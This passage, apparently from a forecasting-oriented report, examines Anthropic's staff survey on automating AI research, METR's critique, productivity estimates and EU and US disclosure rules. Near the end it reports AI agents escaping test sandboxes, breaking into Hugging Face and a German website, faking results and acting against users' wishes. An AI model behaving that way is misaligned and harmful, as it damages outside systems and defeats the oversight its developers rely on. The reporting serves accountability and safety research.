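An internal team wrote up the evidence and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, then ruled that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the case for this ruling was "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, Anthropic also published an assessment of whether the model might sabotage its work, which the company's policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

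In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic drew a much broader conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was "very low". It reasoned that a model unable to replace an entry-level researcher could not automate AI research, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Some of the evidence listed beside the survey suggested otherwise. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had chosen as equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

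### METR's review of the survey

In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of this argument. It agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

The survey's most serious problem was its answer options. The lowest option on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who each put it at 1%. The result could not support a finding of very low risk, because a 40% chance of crossing a threshold within three months would be alarming.

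The survey's wording also suggested which answer was expected. According to METR, the title mentioned ASL-4, the safeguard level above the one Anthropic was using, and the introduction called the survey "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell respondents the survey's purpose, but thought this framing could have led them to understate the model's abilities.

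METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model has crossed a threshold, and one in ten employees, whatever their view, misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 26 say "yes", of whom 18 mean it. A company that checks only the "yes" answers finds the eight mistakes but misses the two people who wrongly said "no", so it reports 18 instead of 20. That is closer than 26, but the remaining error always makes the model look safer.

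People may also give a more reassuring answer when talking to a colleague than on a form. METR rated this a minor issue because it saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But it learned that one of the five people had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" and explained that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

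METR treated the small sample as another minor weakness. Even if all 16 had said "no" from the start, many of their colleagues could have disagreed. If one in six of the technical staff believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Even a perfect survey would not have been enough to support the wider argument. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity.

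METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Reviewers would have no such public record for models that a developer uses only internally, and staff surveys matter most for those models.

METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either adding an answer such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting participants enter their own percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long each participant had used the model, and to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as research spending and the efficiency of its algorithms.

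The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. METR's non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information, and Anthropic could also veto publication, but it did neither. METR was free to tell people that the review was under way, so they would probably have noticed if it had never been published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that participants in a later study of several companies had no right to approve the industry-level report.

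The three months that the survey had asked about were over by 8 May, but that did not settle the question, because Anthropic had asked what engineers *could* build, and nobody had to try building it. By then the company also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Later estimates at Anthropic

Anthropic's later figures are mostly about how much AI speeds up research, which suits the newer version of its threshold, but they measure quite different things.

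| Period | What was measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Output of 16 staff using Opus 4.6 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times, range 1.3 to 8 times | Their own estimates |
| Spring 2026 | Output of 130 research staff using Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median about 4 times | Their own estimates |
| April to June 2026 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Company records |
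| August 2026 | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Claude models |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | Speed of progress on a combined index of tests, compared with the previous 19 months | 1.9 times | METR's analysis |

The February survey's mean depends heavily on its highest answer. If only one person reported working eight times as productively, excluding that person lowers the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2. An earlier survey of heavy users had a mean above 3 but the same median of 2, according to a discussion that wunan started on the forum LessWrong. Including ordinary users in the February survey therefore did not change the median.

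Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes the larger poll. The State of AI notes that the median answer of about 4 was roughly half the eightfold increase in code. Both figures can be right, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the extra code implied at least a doubling of researchers' total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

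Even an accurate productivity figure would not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, because estimates of the increase required differ. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, interprets this as roughly a 40-fold speed-up of staff and rejects the estimate. Its author guesses that about fivefold would be enough, and thinks the *AI 2027* group's model would imply about eightfold. Cotra's range of four to nine times includes both figures. If employees were four times as productive, Anthropic would be a tenth of the way to the threshold by its own estimate and almost there by Redwood's.

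*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version of its August Risk Report than in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. The private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Reporting the survey result as "0 out of 16" had similarly obscured doubts.

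METR combined interviews with internal records for its own assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees, roughly as many as Anthropic had surveyed in February, but could compare their answers with internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

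The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If progress had exactly doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone had raised its pace by a factor of about 1.8. Survey questions can't easily measure the share, because an employee who sees faster progress can't see how fast it would have been without AI.

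### When Claude rates Claude's share of the work

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Claude models rated how much of the company's research and development Claude had led under human supervision.

A model can apply one standard to far more work than a panel of employees could read, and it has no shares in the company. But if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, every Claude model that does the rating may do the same. A newer rater might also apply a different standard, so part of the rise since February could come from a change in the standard. The most useful check would be for people to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal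 risk teams have, and to let them monitor figures like this one.

The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude took on 26% of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The gain would be larger if AI also helped with the other 74%, and smaller if much of Claude's work consisted of low-value experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog similarly objected that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does.

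### Does Google DeepMind contradict itself?

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in the company's own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

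In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are compatible on speed. Suppose easy improvements were running out and progress would have slowed by 20% without AI, but AI made it 25% faster than it would otherwise have been. The pace would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), even though AI was a major factor. More frequent releases may not mean faster progress either, if each new model is a smaller improvement.

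The statements are harder to reconcile on causes. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include Argon, he credited AI with gains that the October report attributed to money and computing power. He gave no figure, so his remark is weak evidence against a measured trend. But a forecaster should not simply ask whether AI "significantly" helps a developer's research, because one company's statements a few weeks apart could support either answer.

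### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

Most of these staff estimates assume that people can tell how much AI helps them. METR tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

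The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 1.3 for February's median of 2 and about 2.7 for the later median of 4. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies, because the trial used much weaker models and the programmers had little practice with some of the tools.

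METR then ran a second trial with newer tools and mentioned the new data in its progress report for February (METR, 2026). Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial may well have underestimated its benefit. As people come to rely on AI, it gets harder to find anyone willing to work without it for comparison.

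The trials complicate METR's criticism of the February survey. The survey's framing and follow-up probably made the model look less capable, but people also tend to overrate AI's help, which would have had the opposite effect. Nobody can say which effect was larger, and adding participants would not remove either.

### A better survey

A better survey would include some questions with checkable answers. The organisers could pick 20 tasks at random from those that entry-level researchers had recently finished, and ask staff how many the model could complete alone to the same standard. They would then run the model on all 20 and have people grade the results without knowing whether the model or a researcher had produced them. If staff expected 12 successes on average and the model completed eight, readers would know to discount the same people's answers about whether it could fully replace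 a researcher.

Each person would answer the replacement question with a probability from 0 to 100% and report how many hours they had used the model. A random half would estimate the chance that the model could do the job within three months, and the other half would estimate the chance that it could not. If the wording had no effect, the two averages would add up to about 100%.

To measure how much AI speeds up research, the organisers could ask staff, "If you lost all AI tools, how many times faster would everyone have to work to keep up the current pace of research?" This wording avoids counting work that is only worth doing because AI makes it easy. Staff would still have to guess, so the organisers should compare their answers with records of computing power and progress, as METR did.

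Participants should be a random sample of everyone who has used the model for a minimum time. A sample of 130, the size of Anthropic's larger poll, gives a margin of error of at most about 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, compared with about 25 for a sample of 16. If some participants misunderstand a question, the organisers should give everyone the same clarification and a chance to answer again, then publish both sets of answers.

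An outside body should collect the answers, so that staff don't have to explain a worrying one to a manager. The evaluators whom Anthropic plans to bring in could do this. They should also ask the same questions every few months at every leading developer. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Separate surveys with different wording would leave the evidence patchy. Questioning 130 people for half an hour each would take 65 hours of a developer's staff time, though running and grading the 20 tasks would take more time.

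## What must AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Unlike surveys and outside reviews, laws do not need the developer's consent. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have made rules about what AI developers must report. Most of these rules concern new releases and accidents. Only the European Union's rules call for developers to predict when their models will become more dangerous, and the predictions go to officials rather than the public.

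### The US reporting rule of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the federal government about its training plans, the results of its safety tests, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the security measures protecting them.

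This rule was promising for forecasters because it applied to plans as well as finished models, whether or not the company meant to release anything. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect the reports every quarter and to ask companies about training runs planned for the next six months. Companies would not have had to report how capable they expected the resulting models to be.

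President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposal. Some companies had already reported under the order, but the public never saw what they sent, because the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

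The Act states these duties in general terms. The voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) details how a company can meet them. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six other experts led the drafting of its safety chapter. They assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing limit within a few years.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They have two weeks to do so.

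Companies that have signed the Code must then give three kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The first is the company's safety framework. The company must approve it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

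The second is a Model Report, which is due by the day of release. It resembles a system card but must contain much more:

- all test results that help to explain the model's serious risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail
- how the company uses the model itself, including to develop other models
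- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its future models may differ in what they can do

If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials see its test results. A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a stronger one is less than a month away.

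The third is a report on any serious incident. The deadline is two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement.

These rules only partly cover unreleased models. Companies submit the notification during development, and the framework must take account of models that the company is developing or using. But the full Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a model that its developer does not intend to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might never have its own report. The Act's preamble is also ambiguous. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but excludes models used only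 for research and development before release.

### The duty to estimate timelines

Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter comes closer to a forecast that only insiders can make than anything in the American laws. It uses "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for capability thresholds. Companies define their own tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must always have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

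For each risk with such tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys, combined forecasts, and estimates it makes with other developers.

Under the measure, the company estimates when it will *have* such a model, not when it will release one. On a plain reading, the estimate should therefore cover a model that the company never releases.

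The Code allows a company to give its estimate as probabilities or as a range of dates, but probabilities are much more useful. Suppose a company puts the chance of reaching its next cyberattack tier at 20% within six months, 50% within a year and 80% within two years, and it reaches the tier after nine months. The Brier scores for the three forecasts are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04 (lower is better). After several such estimates, officials could begin to see whether the company tends to be early or late. If the company had instead written "between six months and three years", the estimate would have been correct but almost useless, and nobody could have calculated a Brier score for it.

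The Code does not require anyone to check how accurate old estimates were, though it lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that a company's safety margin should reflect. Estimates can also become outdated. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, but AI can change a lot in a year. FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, was saturated within 14 months of its launch.

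The estimates are hard to compare because each company sets its own tiers. It would also be hard to judge whether a model had reached some of them. In its public framework, OpenAI describes its top tier for loss of control partly as a model that is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, includes more precise tiers, such as a model that can solve hacking challenges half the time when they would take a typical human expert eight hours. Two people who tested the same model against that definition would probably agree on whether it qualified.

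The estimates also may not cover automated AI research. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of such risks. A company could include this ability in its tiers for loss of control, but it could instead define those tiers by other abilities, such as evading human monitoring.

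### Who has signed, and what they have published

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duty to estimate timelines.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025), but Meta must still obey the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed as signatories either. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act does not mention timeline estimates, so a company outside the Code has no explicit duty to make one.

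Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The public versions of two leading developers' frameworks contain no timeline estimates. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The summary sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not say which tiers OpenAI's models have reached or when OpenAI expects them to reach the next one.

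Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has no section on timelines, but it describes "alert thresholds" set slightly below its main capability thresholds. After a model passes an alert threshold, a later model may cross the main one in the foreseeable future. This gives some early warning, but the framework does not commit Google to telling the public when a model passes an alert threshold. If a model crosses a main threshold and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

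Both companies may be complying with the Code despite the missing estimates, because a summary may omit them and the AI Office receives the unredacted framework. The AI Office may therefore hold predictions from several leading AI developers of the dates when their models will become more dangerous, but outsiders cannot tell how precise those predictions are.

Officials may not have had much time to study these forecasts. When the Commission published the final text in July 2025, the safety chapter's chairs warned that the AI Office was understaffed and had nobody assigned to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit. In July 2026 the signatories and the AI Office discussed copyright, how companies monitor released models, and when a competitor's unsafe release might justify pressing ahead. CADE's *Fourth GPAI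 Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a short summary of the meeting, does not mention forecasts.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties for advanced models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate companies, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

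The AI Office can now demand documents and access to a model so that it can run its own tests. It can require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

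Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. It points out that the Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

The power to test matters most for questions that nobody has answered yet, because demanding documents from a company cannot reveal a result it does not have. For now, the European Commission says the AI Office's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues", regular talks with developers about their safety practices, with formal powers kept for cases where talks are not enough.

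### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic endorsed the law and publishes a separate Frontier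 Compliance Framework to meet it, while OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU.

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the EU Code does. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer tells the Office that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

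Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include an injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself count as an incident.

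From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The totals could settle whether California recorded more than five critical safety incidents in a given year, but not questions about a named developer. Because the rules cover so few companies, the Office may also have to keep the details vague to protect their identities.

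The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is less than a thousandth of the maximum EU fine, although one case could cover several violations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

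Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The other two states' laws rely mainly on companies' reports about themselves. None of the three states requires a developer to estimate when it will reach its next threshold.

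### Could federal law override the states?

A US federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law to replace many of them.

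An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In early December 2026 California's law was still in force, and New York and Illinois were due to begin applying theirs within weeks. But the state laws remain vulnerable to a change in federal policy, as the fate of the 2023 order suggests. Anyone who writes a forecasting question that depends on a state's reports should therefore specify how it resolves if the reports stop.

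### The rules compared

| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Take effect January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Companies training or planning models above 10²⁶ operations | Providers of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Code binds only signatories | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers |
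| What they report | Training plans, security, test results | Models in development, frameworks, Model Reports, incidents | Frameworks, release reports, internal-use risks, incidents | Frameworks and incidents; audits in Illinois |
| When | Continuously; quarterly under the proposed rule | During development, at release, then at least every six months in most cases; incidents within 2–15 days | At release; internal-use summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours in New York; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
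| Who sees it | Federal officials | AI Office; the public may see summaries | The public sees frameworks and release reports; officials see the rest | The public sees frameworks; officials receive incident reports |
| Do unreleased models count? | Yes | Partly | Yes, through internal-use summaries | Broadly as in California |
| Are forecasts required? | Plans only | Yes, under the Code | No | No |
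| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the Defense Production Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that |

### What stays with officials

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code finishes a model in February, finds in March that it has crossed a capability threshold, and releases it in September. The Commission would have learned that an advanced model was coming when training began or soon after. If the company followed California's default schedule, state officials would have a summary of the risks from internal use by about June. The public would have to wait until September. If the company never released the model, these laws might not require it to tell the public that the model existed, and people would have to rely on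 a voluntary publication such as Anthropic's Risk Report.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Details of a model's tests and safeguards can help people misuse it, and the Model Report's section on the next six months would help competitors. The AI Act therefore requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. It also lets companies redact what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

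Confidentiality may also make reports more honest. A company that expects journalists and shareholders to read its estimate has a reason to give a range so wide that it cannot be wrong. The *Code of Practice* tries to ease companies' fear of being wrong by recognising that what they tell the AI Office about future developments may change.

These arguments are much weaker for a timeline estimate alone, which reveals far less than the evidence behind it. An estimate might encourage a rival to hurry, but the heads of AI companies already announce such dates as goals. Sam Altman, for example, announced OpenAI's goal of having a true AI researcher by March 2028. If a date is safe to announce as a goal, it is probably safe to publish as a forecast.

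The Code does limit the developer's control of the evidence in one way. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe. The evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but that procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would increase the danger. By comparison, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its February Risk Report altogether. But the Code guarantees this access only for models already on the market, when the developer's staff may have known the answer for months.

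## How reliable is what AI developers report about themselves?

A developer's report is useful only if it is honest, reasonably complete and on time. Laws requiring such reports are too new to have much of a record. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the evidence so far comes from voluntary reports and one serious incident.

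### What outside graders have found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data and how people use them. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Part of the fall in 2025 came from adding new questions and some secretive companies to the index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

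Effort also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index did considerably better than those that left the researchers to search for information. A company that scored higher may simply have had more staff to fill in the forms.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and found a median of 18%. They calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

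For the more recent *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed. For information sharing, the panel gave one B+, two B−s and six grades of D+ or lower. The panel thought the leading companies were better at describing their work than at making it safe, and gave no company more than a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme dangers.

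The institute depends partly on companies' cooperation. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered its survey for the first time in the previous edition. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel also found that between editions Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger levels.

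All three assessments mainly measure what companies publish or promise, so a developer could score well for disclosing an incorrect test result.

### Late, missing and disputed system cards

Before SB 53 took effect, companies decided for themselves when to publish a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

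SB 53 now requires such reports at release and obliges large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times.

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for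 long periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report, so it settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it released the product.

The second complaint is easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits the company to placing each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level.

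That reply covers cyberattacks, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately, in which case the dispute is about whether it also had to publish them. These are allegations by a watchdog, and a court might side with OpenAI. But a forecasting question opened in May on which tier Astra would reach for loss of control could not have been resolved from its system card.

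### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outsiders have since reconstructed much of what happened, so it is possible to compare what OpenAI knew with what it reported.

| What happened | When | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents | May | August | OpenAI |
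| Agents hijacked a German website | May | Early September | Reuters |
| The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
| About 700 agents took part | 11–13 July | 26 August | METR and Redwood Research |

OpenAI told the public within a day of finding evidence against its own agents, much faster than any law requires. But it had taken about a week to notice the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents.

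Further details came slowly. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its original announcement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's, and it left out the instructions researchers had given the agents.

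SB 53 played no part in this. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes behaviour during safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law.

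The 15-day deadline in SB 53 also starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have less to report than a careful one.

A developer's failure to report incidents is weak evidence that it had none. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, and warned that other developers might have had similar incidents. By early September, Meta had disclosed one too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, speaks of "80 known incidents". A forecasting question about the number of incidents would need to specify whose count to use.

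### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

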